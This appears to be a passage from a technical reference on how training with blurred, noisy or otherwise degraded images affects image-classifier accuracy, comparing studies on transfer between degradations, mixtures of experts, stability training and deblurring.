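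Vasiljevic and colleagues attribute the weaker recovery to the task itself, because blur smears the colours of neighbouring objects across their boundary. *On the Design of Privacy-Aware Cameras* (2022), which trained a later segmentation network on street scenes with realistic defocus blur, also observed that blur makes object boundaries harder to perceive. At radius 8, however, the score near edges recovered 41% of its loss, almost the same share as the score for all pixels. One would expect it to recover much less if boundaries were the whole problem.

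The original segmentation network was trained on VOC and the larger COCO dataset, but the fine-tuning used only VOC. That could account for some of the accuracy lost on sharp images and might also have limited the recovery on blurred ones. Fine-tuning on both datasets would show how much of the remaining gap comes from blur.

### What the recovery says about the cause

The lack of blurred training images was clearly the main cause of the accuracy loss from moderate blur in classification. After training on blurred images, VGG-16 reached 88.43% at radius 8 with no change to its architecture, only 2.45 points below the original network's accuracy on sharp images. Lost information and a poor architecture can therefore together account for at most about 2.45 points of the original 29.91-point loss, and longer training might have narrowed the gap further.

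This conclusion depends on the lenient top-5 score. Blur could remove the detail that separates two breeds of terrier, but top-5 accuracy would stay high if the network still put both among its first five guesses. Borkar and Karam's lower top-1 recovery for blur is consistent with this, but their weaker network and different range of blur could also explain it.

Pei and colleagues trained and tested VGG-16 on images with motion blur 40 pixels long and reached 59.0% accuracy, compared with 81.0% when they trained and tested it on clean images. They suggest that the blur had destroyed some of the information that distinguishes the categories. But adding clean images and shorter blurs to the training set raised accuracy on the same test to 61.3%, so the blurred images still contained information that the first network had not learned to use. The mixed training set had seven versions of each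 photograph instead of one, which may be why mixing helped here, whereas Vasiljevic and colleagues did slightly better by training on blur of radius 8 alone.

Pei and colleagues' results also show that the accuracy lost despite matched training can depend on the architecture. When trained and tested on images with the strongest simulated underwater blur, VGG-16 reached 74.9%, about six points below its clean accuracy, while AlexNet reached 57.4%, about 14 points below its own. Both networks received the same images, so lost information cannot explain AlexNet's larger drop. For the longest motion blur, however, the two networks lost about the same number of points.

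Matched training has also helped vision transformers, which, unlike these older convolutional networks, divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), fine-tuning on Gaussian blur or noise improved their accuracy on new images with the same degradation. The strongest blur in training gave the largest gain on blurred images.

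Nearly all of this evidence comes from synthetic degradation, where the same program degrades the training and test images. Pei and colleagues also collected real photographs of hazy scenes in 20 categories. VGG-16 scored 62.3% on them after training on clear photographs and 81.2% after training on hazy ones. It scored 98.0% on clear photographs, so training on hazy ones recovered roughly half of the difference. But the clear and hazy photographs show different scenes, and some of the hazy ones may be harder to classify for reasons other than haze. Mixing clear photographs into the training set lowered accuracy on the hazy ones to 76.7%, a much larger drop than Vasiljevic and colleagues found when they kept sharp images in their mix.

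## Whether the gains carry over to other degradations

Matched training helps when the operator knows in advance what will be wrong with the images, but often nobody knows. An outdoor camera may produce blurry images one week and noisy ones the next, and a network fine-tuned on blur is of little use on the noisy images unless some of its gain carries over.

The experiments on this question used different networks, datasets and scores, which makes their accuracies hard to compare. A transfer ratio helps. For a network trained on degradation A and tested on degradation B,

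transfer ratio = (accuracy on B after training on A − accuracy on B before training) / (accuracy on B after training on B − accuracy on B before training)

A ratio of 1 means training on A helped with B as much as matched training did. A ratio of 0 means it didn't help, and a negative ratio means it lowered accuracy on B. None of the studies reports this ratio. It was calculated for this reference from their published figures, and it becomes unreliable when matched training raises accuracy by only a few points, because a small random change in accuracy then changes the ratio a lot.

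The closest published measure to the transfer ratio is the overlapping score, which *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* proposes for finding flaws in a set of test degradations. According to *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), two corruptions overlap more when training on each makes a network more robust to the other. The overlapping score combines both directions, whereas the transfer ratio keeps them separate, which is useful because they can differ considerably.

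### From one blur to another

Vasiljevic and colleagues tested each of their fine-tuned VGG-16 networks on several kinds of blur. The table gives top-5 accuracy at scale 256.

| Training images | Defocus, radius 4 | Defocus, radius 8 | Camera shake | Horizontal line, length 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no fine-tuning | 81.48% | 60.97% | 69.02% | 83.32% |
| Sharp and radius 4 | 89.84% | 66.90% | 73.18% | 81.09% |
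| Sharp and radius 8 | 85.39% | 87.88% | 79.60% | 80.62% |
| Sharp and radii 2, 4, 6, 8 | 89.44% | 87.01% | 80.78% | 80.66% |
| Sharp and camera shake | 87.79% | 82.36% | 88.84% | 88.52% |

Training on camera shake helped a great deal with defocus. At radius 8, compared with training on sharp images and radius 8, the ratio is

(82.36 − 60.97) / (87.88 − 60.97) = 21.39 / 26.91 = 0.79

In the other direction, training on the four defocus radii raised accuracy on camera shake by 11.76 points, about 59% of the 19.82-point gain from training on shake itself.

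A change in severity mattered more than a change from camera shake to defocus. Training on radius 4 gained only 5.93 points at radius 8, a ratio of 0.22. Moderate blur in training does improve accuracy on severe blur, as Vasiljevic and colleagues say, but only slightly. Training on radius 8 had a ratio of 0.47 at radius 4, where training on camera shake again did better, with a ratio of 0.75.

The frequencies that each disk removes may explain part of this. A disk of radius 8 removes patterns that repeat about every 13 pixels, whereas a disk of radius 4 leaves them at about 60% of their amplitude. A network trained on radius 4 is therefore never trained on images that lack those patterns. Camera-shake training was also more varied, which probably kept the network from overfitting to any one kernel.

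Straight-line motion blur was the exception. No network was trained on it, so there is no matched gain from which to calculate a ratio. Training on camera shake raised accuracy on horizontal motion blur from 83.32% to 88.52%, while training on the mix of four defocus radii lowered it to 80.66%. The other two defocus mixes lowered it by similar amounts, so a single unlucky training run probably isn't the cause.

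Vasiljevic and colleagues point out that disk blur weakens fine detail in every direction, while line blur weakens it in only one. This explains why training on defocus blur might not help with line blur, but not why it reduced accuracy, since the original network had never trained on line blur either. The fine-tuned networks may have learned to rely on coarse shapes whenever a picture looked blurred, and so made less use of the detail that a horizontal smear leaves intact. Some random shake paths are nearly straight, so training on them would give a network practice with that detail.

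Leaving out sharp images made transfer much worse. The network trained only on radius 8 scored 67.03% at radius 4, 60.52% on camera shake and 28.02% on the horizontal line, all below the original network, even though radius 4 is a milder version of the blur used in training. This kind of harm comes from a training set with no variety, not from a conflict between two degradations.

### Between blur and noise

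Dodge and Karam asked in 2017 whether training on Gaussian noise helps with Gaussian blur, and vice versa. They tested each of their fine-tuned VGG-16 networks on both degradations at ten severities. They scored each network by the area under its accuracy curve, which is in effect its average accuracy over all severities. On Caltech101, noise training raised the blur score only from 0.35 to 0.40, and blur training left the noise score unchanged at 0.58.

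They ran the same test on three more datasets. Each cell with three scores lists, in order, the results of training on clean images, on the other degradation, and on the matching one.

| Dataset | Scores on blur | Ratio, noise to blur | Scores on noise | Ratio, blur to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Caltech256 | 0.20, 0.19, 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.34, 0.37, 0.54 | 0.15 |
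| Scene67 | 0.14, 0.17, 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.20, 0.22, 0.49 | 0.07 |
| 50 ImageNet categories | 0.28, 0.30, 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.52, 0.49, 0.77 | −0.12 |

Rounding in the published scores can shift these ratios by about 0.05, so the differences between datasets mean little. Transfer was close to zero in both directions.

The networks seem to have learned remedies specific to the degradation they were trained on. Against noise, for example, early layers could learn to average neighbouring pixels, which wouldn't help with an image that is already too smooth. The opposite effects of blur and noise on high frequencies don't by themselves explain the result, because both make fine detail hard to use. A network that handled noise by relying on coarse shapes should therefore handle blur better too.

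The two remedies are at least compatible. A single network trained on clean, noisy and blurred images scored 0.80 on noise and 0.68 on blur on Caltech101, nearly as well as the specialised networks, so VGG-16 had enough capacity for both. The specialised networks lacked examples of the other degradation, which the mixture of experts that Dodge and Karam later built supplies through separate networks.

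### Training on one, two or eight kinds of image

Geirhos and colleagues published the largest of the early tests in August 2018. They trained ResNet-50 from scratch on 16-class-ImageNet, using nine kinds of image: ordinary colour photographs, greyscale, low contrast, blur, high-pass filtering, phase noise, rotation, salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise.

| Training images | Networks | Epochs |
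|---|---|---|
| One kind only | 9 | 100 |
| Uniform noise and one other kind, half each | 9 | 200 |
| Eight kinds in equal shares, without uniform or without salt-and-pepper noise | 2 | 200 |

Geirhos and colleagues degraded the images anew during training, choosing the strength at random from the levels used in the tests. They never combined two manipulations on one image, except that they converted images to greyscale and set the contrast to 30% before adding either kind of noise. To compare networks, they tested each kind of image at one intermediate severity.

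Training on a single degradation slightly improved accuracy on others in a few cases and reduced it in some. Every network tested on a kind of noise it had not trained on, whether salt-and-pepper or uniform, scored close to chance (6.25%). This includes the networks trained on one of these kinds and tested on the other, even though the two look much alike to humans.

More variety in training hardly helped. The two networks trained on eight kinds of image did well on all eight, but on the noise left out of their training they reached only 11% to 14%, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it. Taking chance as the accuracy before training, the transfer ratio is at most

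(14 − 6.25) / (70 − 6.25) = 0.12

Both approximations tend to overstate transfer, since the true ratio is lower if an ordinary network scores a little above chance or if matched training does better than 70%.

Networks trained on uniform noise and a second kind of image did better than networks trained on a single kind, even on a few degradations that neither group had trained on. However, they had also trained for twice as long. One of the nine "pairs" was uniform noise alone for 200 epochs, and that network did better than the one trained on uniform noise for 100. Geirhos and colleagues therefore caution that much of the improvement may come from longer training rather than variety. A full control would have trained every single-kind network for 200 epochs.

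The confound of longer training doesn't weaken the result for the omitted noise, because the two networks that trained longer still failed on it. Those networks saw each kind of image for the equivalent of only 25 epochs, a quarter of what the single-kind networks had. That was still enough for them to learn all eight kinds.

Both kinds of noisy image were greyscale and low in contrast, so a difference in colour or contrast can't explain the failure to transfer between them either. But the reduced contrast may have made salt-and-pepper noise unusually easy to learn. At low contrast, the picture contains no black or white pixels, so all such pixels must be noise, and a network could learn to ignore them. That would not help against uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a different amount. Geirhos and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, transfer should be better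 at full contrast, where the picture also contains black and white.

Testing at one severity could also hide a modest gain. Suppose an ordinary network falls to chance at a certain noise level, and training on other degradations lets it tolerate noise 50% stronger. If the test uses noise at twice the original level, both networks score at chance and the test misses the gain. Dodge and Karam's average over ten severities would show it.

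### Which differences in design matter

The gains carried over narrowly, but they were not always confined to one named type of degradation. Most of the gains carried over between camera shake and defocus, almost none carried over between two kinds of noise, and training on defocus reduced accuracy on another kind of blur. Names such as "blur" and "noise" are evidently a poor guide to which degradations a network will handle similarly.

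The studies also differ in other ways that could affect transfer. Vasiljevic and colleagues and Dodge and Karam started from a network already trained on ordinary photographs and kept some clean images in training. Geirhos and colleagues started from random weights, and when they trained a network on a single kind of image, they included no separate share of ordinary colour photographs. The lack of earlier training on clean images could explain some of the harm to these networks' accuracy on other degradations, but not the result for the networks trained on eight kinds of image, one of which was ordinary colour.

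Severity is another candidate, and the one that later work took up first.

### Gaussian noise as general training

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, reported a result that seems to contradict the earlier ones. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, adding Gaussian noise to half of each batch, and tested it on ImageNet-C, whose 15 corruptions include three kinds of noise. Average top-1 accuracy on the other 12 corruptions rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean images barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

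Noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, worked best. That is about 127 grey levels, stronger than any noise in Dodge and Karam's training. When Rusak and colleagues instead drew the strength from five values between 0.08 and 0.38, the network did better on Gaussian noise but reached only 45.2% on the other corruptions. Training from random weights for 120 epochs also gave worse results than fine-tuning.

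The table shows top-1 accuracy for each corruption outside the noise group, averaged over five severities, with the fixed noise strength of 0.5.

| Corruption | Ordinary ResNet-50 | After noise training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted-glass blur | 27% | 38% | +11 |
| Pixelation | 45% | 55% | +10 |
| JPEG | 53% | 62% | +9 |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 47% | +8 |
| Zoom blur | 36% | 42% | +6 |
| Frost | 38% | 44% | +6 |
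| Elastic distortion | 45% | 50% | +5 |
| Motion blur | 39% | 43% | +4 |
| Snow | 33% | 35% | +2 |
| Brightness | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| Low contrast | 39% | 39% | 0 |
| Fog | 46% | 44% | −2 |

Noise training improved results on nine of the twelve corruptions, so it can help with more than noise. The gains were largest on corruptions that alter fine detail. There was no gain on fog, low contrast or brightness, which mainly change broad areas of the picture. Yin and colleagues' ResNet-50 with high frequencies removed showed much the same pattern.

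This contradicts Dodge and Karam less than it first appears to. Defocus blur lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 37 points, from 76% to 39%, and noise training recovered 8 of them. Rusak and colleagues did not train on defocus, but if matched training fully restored clean accuracy, the transfer ratio from noise to defocus would be about 0.2. Training with the weaker mixture of noise strengths, which is closer to Dodge and Karam's, raised accuracy on defocus by 4 points, for a ratio of about 0.1 on the same assumption. Dodge and Karam's ratios from noise to blur ran from −0.05 to 0.14. If matched training did not fully restore accuracy, Rusak and colleagues' ratios would be somewhat higher, but still far below the 0.79 from camera shake to defocus.

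Across all twelve corruptions, noise training recovered 4.8 of the 33.8 points lost, or 14%. This was enough to beat almost every earlier method, because rival methods differ by a few points on this benchmark. Matched training can recover much more.

The contradiction with Geirhos and colleagues is sharper, because it concerns transfer from one noise to another. In Rusak and colleagues' tests, training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on impulse noise, ImageNet-C's name for salt-and-pepper noise, from 24% to 57%. They also trained a network on speckle noise, whose strength depends on the brightness of each pixel. That raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 29% to 55%. Training on ImageNet-C's own levels of Gaussian noise raised it to 67%, so the transfer ratio from speckle to Gaussian noise is

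(55 − 29) / (67 − 29) = 0.68

Rusak and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to severity, since Geirhos and colleagues had used much stronger noise. They are partly right, because although uniform noise with a width of 0.9 has a standard deviation of 0.52, about the same as Rusak's, Geirhos's reduced contrast made it about three and a half times as strong relative to the picture. However, Geirhos's training also included much weaker noise, which at a width of 0.1 was well below Rusak's even after allowing for contrast. The network should have learned something transferable from the weaker levels, so severity is probably not the whole explanation. Rusak's training also differed in using pretrained weights, half-clean batches and full-contrast images, and nobody varied these one at a time.

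Rusak and colleagues mention that Ford and others had found only a weak effect from training with Gaussian noise in 2019. Ford's group trained an Inception v3 from scratch and added noise to every image, with its strength drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum. Rusak's group fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and kept half of the images clean. Small choices in the training recipe thus seem to determine whether training on noise visibly improves accuracy on other degradations.

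Rusak and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a second network, which learned during training to produce whatever noise caused the most errors. Accuracy on snow rose to 36% when this generator could only add independent noise to each pixel, and to 39% when it could produce patterns up to three pixels wide. The patterns look a little like snowflakes, and Rusak and colleagues attribute the gain to that resemblance.

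### Similarity between training and test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, made resemblance measurable. Their term augmentation covers any change to the training images, whether or not it lowers their quality. They started from a network trained in the ordinary way and read out the activations of its last hidden layer, f̂(x), for an image x. The effect of a change t is the average shift it causes in those activations:

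f(t) = average over images of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)]

Two changes are similar if they shift the activations in a similar direction and by a similar amount, even if one is a blur and the other isn't. To compare a whole training scheme with a test corruption c, Mintun and colleagues drew a large sample A of the scheme's changes and took the closest one:

d = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

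They call d the minimal sample distance. It depends only on the closest change, because a network can learn from rare examples. To check this, they trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training was almost zero.

The main test used nine common image changes, five geometric and four that alter colour, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 possible combinations. Networks made fewer errors when their training included a change close to the test corruption. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the distance and the error had a rank correlation above 0.6 (1 would mean the two rankings agree exactly).

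Although none of the nine changes is a blur, sliding an image sideways and overlaying it on the original looks like motion blur. Training schemes that did this improved accuracy on motion blur, while colour changes did not. Frosted-glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, was closer to noise than to blur for the training schemes examined. In Rusak's table, it is also the corruption on which noise training improved accuracy most.

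This account fits the 2016 blur results fairly well. Camera shake is a broad training set, and among 10,000 random paths some will blur an image almost as a disk does and others almost as a line does. Four disks are a narrow set without a line. The distance therefore depends on the direction of transfer, as the transfer ratios do (0.79 from shake to defocus, 0.59 from defocus to shake). The account could also explain why two noises that look alike to people are unrelated for a network, since the distance is based on the network's activations rather than on appearance. Mintun and colleagues did not calculate distances for these older experiments, so both explanations remain guesses.

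The measure fails to predict error on brightness and, for one training method, on fog. It also places a new test corruption called blue sample noise far from ImageNet-C's impulse noise, although the two are conceptually similar and every training method improved performance on blue sample noise.

If similarity explains the gains on ImageNet-C, they should be smaller on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues generated 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least like ImageNet-C's, and adjusted their severity until an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors on them as on ImageNet-C. The last column gives the error reduction on the new set as a share of the reduction on ImageNet-C.

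| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| Rusak's learned noise, with patterns | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| AugMix (mixtures of common image changes) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| AugMix with DeepAugment (images altered by a perturbed network) | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

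Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix keeps most of its gain on the new corruptions while Patch Gaussian loses most of its gain. Several networks whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation, including a vision transformer, did about as well or better on the new corruptions, so the new set isn't simply harder. Averages also hide large differences among the new corruptions. AugMix with DeepAugment cut the error on a single-frequency wave pattern by 31 points, but on inverse sparkles by only about two.

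Geirhos and colleagues had argued that training on distortions can't solve the problem, because the number of possible distortions is unlimited. Mintun and colleagues offer a partial reply. A network only needs to train on something close to each distortion it will meet, and a small share of similar examples is enough. Adding many dissimilar changes raises the error much less than adding a few similar ones lowers it, so a broad mixture does little harm. This answers the objection for corruptions that resemble something in the mixture, but not for inverse sparkles.

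### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Broad mixtures have remained the usual approach. *Suppress and Diversify* (August 2026) still describes data augmentation as a dominant direction in work on corruption robustness. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), Siedel, Regmi and colleagues trained networks on computer-generated pictures repainted in other styles, combined with a standard set of random image changes. The networks reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of ImageNet-C. This is good evidence that a network can do well on noise and blur without much training on either, at least with ten categories. On TinyImageNet-C, which has more categories, they reached 50.86%. Both tests use the familiar corruption types, so they don't measure how much of the gain would carry over to dissimilar ones.

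Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, returned to the older design of repairing a network for one corruption at a time. Their method alternates ordinary fine-tuning with a step that makes the network attend to the same regions in a corrupted image as in the clean one. They found that a repair for one corruption rarely reduced robustness to the others. This is better than some of the 2018 results, where repairs did harm, but it doesn't show that the gains transfer, because a repair that leaves robustness to other corruptions unchanged has a transfer ratio of zero. Their scores on the standard benchmarks are well above AugMix's, but they don't measure transfer either, because Zhang and colleagues tested each corruption with a network repaired for it.

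The evidence from related tasks is mixed. *Universal Image Restoration Pre-training via Degradation Classification* (2025) describes a network that restores damaged images. When it was trained to remove Gaussian noise and then motion blur, it did 7.48 dB worse on the blur than a network that started from random weights. Teaching it to identify the type of degradation reduced the gap to 2.56 dB. *Generalizable Image Repair for Robust Visual Control* (2025) covers a controller that steers by camera. Training on varied images helped the controller slightly overall, but it struggled with fog and snow, which it had not trained on. Rusak's noise training had also helped little or not at all with those two corruptions.

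The clearest positive result comes from recognising individual animals. *DARA* (2026) adds small correction modules to a network and a router that chooses among them for each picture. On corruptions absent from its training, it did better than ordinary fine-tuning and fine-tuning with AugMix on all four animal datasets. Identifying an individual animal is a different task from sorting pictures into a thousand categories, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

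How well the gains appear to carry over also depends on which corruptions count as unseen. *BIRD* (2025), which transfers robustness from one network to another, follows a common design. It trains on 15 corruption types and tests on four held-out ones (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). Two of the four closely resemble corruptions in the training set. Speckle noise had a transfer ratio of 0.68 to Gaussian noise in Rusak's results, and Gaussian blur is similar to defocus blur. Mintun and colleagues warned in 2021 that these extra corruptions are too similar to the main set to serve as an independent test.

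## Alternatives to fine-tuning on one degradation

A network fine-tuned on noise gains almost nothing on blur, so an obvious remedy is to train one network on both. Dodge and Karam did this in 2017 as a baseline for a more elaborate method. In each training batch for their VGG-16, half the images were clean, a quarter were noisy and a quarter were blurred.

On all four datasets, this single network scored at most 0.03 lower on noise and 0.05 lower on blur than the specialised networks. It had half as many examples of each degradation per batch, which may explain part of the gap.

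Dodge and Karam also cite a result from Zhou and colleagues, whose network trained on both blur and noise made far more errors than networks trained on only one of them. But that network was tested on images with both blur and noise, which were harder, so the result doesn't show that one network struggles to learn several degradations.

### Three experts and a gate

A mixture of experts combines several specialised networks, and a further network, the gate, decides how much each one counts. Jacobs and colleagues proposed the idea in 1991. Dodge and Karam's experts were their three VGG-16 networks for clean, noisy and blurred images. Every image x goes through all three, and the mixture adds up their probabilities:

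p_mix(x) = w_clean(x) · p_clean(x) + w_noise(x) · p_noise(x) + w_blur(x) · p_blur(x)

The weights w come from the gate, depend on the image and sum to one. If each weight is 1/3, the mixture is a plain average. As an invented example, take a noisy photograph of a cat and only three categories, with gate weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean expert | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
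| Noise expert | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Blur expert | 0.150 | 0.700 | 0.150 |
| Plain average | 0.317 | 0.500 | 0.183 |
| Mixture | 0.515 | 0.360 | 0.125 |

The mixture correctly predicts "cat", with a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.515. The plain average gives "dog" because the two experts that never trained on noise together outweigh the one that did. Using only the most confident expert would also give "dog", since the blur expert assigns it a probability of 70%.

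The gate needs target weights to learn from. For each type of degradation and each severity, Dodge and Karam took the validation images degraded in that way and searched for the weights that minimise

−Σ_x log(Σ_m w_m · p_m(x))

where p_m(x) is the probability that expert m gives to the correct category of image x. They used validation images because the experts already fitted the training images too well.

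They found that the best weights for individual images were hard to predict. This is probably because, under the formula, the best choice for a single image is to give all the weight to the expert that assigns the correct category the highest probability, and that expert may change from one noisy photograph to the next. A blend does better over many images because the logarithm heavily penalises any image on which a lone expert gives the correct category a probability near zero. The resulting weights were roughly equal at low severity, but at high severity most of the weight went to the matching expert.

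The gate itself is tiny, with seven convolutional layers and 98,500 parameters, compared with about 135 million for each expert. Its training minimises

‖g(x) − w‖² + 0.01 · ‖g(x)‖²

where g(x) is the gate's output and w the target for that type and severity. The second term pulls the weights slightly towards equality. In use, the gate receives only the image, with no information about what is wrong with it.

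The scores below are average accuracies over all severities of blur and noise.

| | Caltech101 | Caltech256 | Scene67 | 50 ImageNet categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| One network trained on both | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Plain average of the experts | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Only the expert with the largest weight | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
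| Mixture of experts | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.73 |

The mixture did best on every dataset, but most of the improvement came from training on degraded images. On Caltech101, a single network trained on both degradations scored 0.28 higher than the network trained on clean images, and the mixture scored another 0.02 higher. Using only the expert with the largest weight worked almost as well as blending all three, so recognising the degradation mattered more than the exact weights.

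The mixture also has three times as many parameters as the single network, and averaging several networks often improves accuracy even when none of them is specialised. Dodge and Karam did not compare the mixture with three networks that had all trained on both degradations, which would have been a fairer comparison.

### Smaller mixtures, and more degradations

Dodge and Karam also made the mixture smaller by adapting only the experts' earlier layers and having them share the later ones. The gate then weights the experts' feature maps instead of their final probabilities, and the shared layers run only once. Sharing the fully connected layers cut the average number of parameters from 405 million to 164 million. Scores rose slightly, to 0.52 on Caltech256 and 0.47 on Scene67. Dodge and Karam suggest this is because the experts could no longer overfit these layers to the degraded images.

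Sharing the last three convolutional layers as well reduced the total to 150 million parameters, only about 11% more than a single VGG-16. This version scored 0.51 on Caltech256 and 0.48 on Scene67, clearly better than the single network trained on both degradations, but the difference on Caltech101 was small. It saves more memory than time because convolutional layers account for most of the computation in VGG-16, and ten of the thirteen still have to run three times.

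The more serious limit is that the designer has to know the degradations in advance. The mixture has no expert for motion blur or fog, and neither the experts nor the gate was trained on images that were both blurred and noisy. Adding an expert for each new type would also make the mixture larger.

The mixture's advantage over a single network nearly disappeared when *Distortion Robust Image Classification using Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2018) compared the two on five degradations. Averaged over these and clean images, the mixture scored 65.29% on CIFAR-10 and 49.14% on ImageNet, while the single network scored 64.95% and 48.79%. The paper proposes a rival method, so the mixture may not have been tuned as carefully as its inventors would have tuned it. Even so, a gain of about a third of a percentage point hardly justifies several extra networks.

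*Quality Classified Image Analysis with Application to Face Detection and Recognition* (2018) describes a similar system for faces, which sends each image to the few detectors or classifiers best suited to its quality and combines their outputs.

### Stability training

Another approach is to train a network to give the same answer whether or not an image has noise. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, added a second term to the usual loss:

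L = L₀(x) + α · L_stab(x, x′)

L_stab(x, x′) = −Σ_j P(j|x) · log P(j|x′)

Here x is a clean image, x′ is the same image with Gaussian noise, P(j|x) is the network's probability for category j, and α sets the strength of the second term. Suppose the network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10% on the clean image, but 60% and 40% on the noisy one. The stability loss is then 0.55, compared with 0.33 if the network also gave 90% and 10% on the noisy image.

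Stability training applies the correct label only to the clean image and trains the network to produce a similar output for the noisy copy, whereas ordinary augmentation applies the label to the noisy image too. Zheng and colleagues chose this design because plain noise augmentation had worked badly. In a task that ranks images by similarity, augmentation lowered the score from 7,312 to 6,300 at a noise level of σ = 0.1 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) and to 5,065 at σ = 0.2. One weakness of stability training is that a wrong answer on the clean image becomes the target for the noisy one.

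They first trained an Inception network normally, then fine-tuned only its fully connected layers with the new loss. The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet.

| | Clean | JPEG quality 50 | JPEG quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.8% | 75.1% | 61.1% |
| Stability training | 77.9% | 75.7% | 67.9% |

At JPEG quality 10, stability training recovered 6.8 of the 16.7 points lost, or 41%, with no loss on clean images. The network had trained on Gaussian noise, not JPEG compression, so this is an early example of a gain carrying over to another degradation. But Zheng and colleagues did not test blur, or compare the method with plain noise augmentation on ImageNet classification.

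Dodge and Karam considered the result of limited use because networks were already robust to JPEG. But the first row of the table shows a loss of 16.7 points, which is too large to call the networks robust.

Hendrycks and Dietterich later tried stability training on ImageNet-C, but Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff compared it more directly with augmentation in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (2019). They trained a ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet categories for 30 epochs on clean images, then for 10 more with one of the two methods. With Gaussian noise in both training and testing, augmentation without clean images did better only around σ = 0.05, and stability training did better at other noise levels. Augmentation with badly chosen settings ruined accuracy on clean images, while stability training was much less sensitive to its settings.

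Stability training and data augmentation differed more clearly in how they transferred to other distortions. When Laermann and colleagues trained on images shrunk to thumbnails and enlarged again, even the best augmented network did almost 10% worse on JPEG images than a network without any such training, while stability training neither helped nor hurt. Stability training with Gaussian noise gave the method's best results on every noise-like distortion they tested, including JPEG and thumbnails. Training on noise-like distortions did not noticeably help with rotated or shifted images.

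Stability training also processed twice as many images per epoch as augmentation. Doubling the epochs for augmentation improved its best result only slightly, so the extra images probably don't explain the difference.

### Removing detail at random

*Distortion Robust Image Classification* proposes DCT-Net, which trains VGG-16 on images with varying amounts of detail removed instead of on a specific kind of noise or blur. For each training image, the method applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses, to the whole image instead of to small blocks. It then draws a random threshold between 0 and 50, sets every coefficient smaller than the threshold to zero, and converts the result back into an image. A threshold of 0 changes nothing, and a high one removes most of the fine detail. After training, the network classifies photographs without the transform.

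The network is meant to learn not to depend on weak coefficients. This could help against both blur and noise, because blur shrinks the coefficients for fine detail and noise masks them. The ImageNet results below include an average over five degradations (Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, speckle noise, Gaussian blur and motion blur), calculated from the published scores.

| VGG-16 | Clean images | Average of five degradations |
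|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.60% | 25.6% |
| Fine-tuned on all five degradations | 74.12% | 43.5% |
| Mixture of experts | 72.85% | 44.4% |
| DCT-Net | 87.50% | 48.1% |

The fine-tuned networks in *Distortion Robust Image Classification using Deep Convolutional Neural Network* seem unusually weak, which may explain why, surprisingly, a network never trained on these degradations did better than one trained on all five. The paper presents its network fine-tuned on Gaussian blur as the method of Vasiljevic and colleagues, but that network scored 55.36% on clean images, whereas their own lost only 0.3 points on sharp images.

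On CIFAR-10, DCT-Net was slightly worse on Gaussian noise than the network fine-tuned on everything (57.06% against 57.95%), but much better on both kinds of blur. Some of its gain comes from a second change, a gradual increase in dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. Without the increase, its overall ImageNet score fell from 54.66% to 53.41%.

### Repairing the image first

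All of these methods change the network, but an operator could instead repair the image. Vasiljevic and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a defocus blur of radius 8. They gave an established deblurring program the exact blur kernel, which a real system would have to estimate.

| Network and input | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original VGG-16, sharp images | 90.60% |
| Original VGG-16, blurred images | 61.57% |
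| Original VGG-16, deblurred images | 87.00% |
| Fine-tuned on sharp images and four blur radii, blurred images | 87.15% |
| Fine-tuned on radius 8 only, blurred images | 88.3% |

Deblurring and fine-tuning on the mixture were about equally accurate, differing by 0.15 points, or 15 photographs out of 10,000. But deblurring took about four minutes per image on a modern graphics processor, or nearly 28 days for the whole test on one processor. The fine-tuned network took no longer than the original and did not require the blur kernel.

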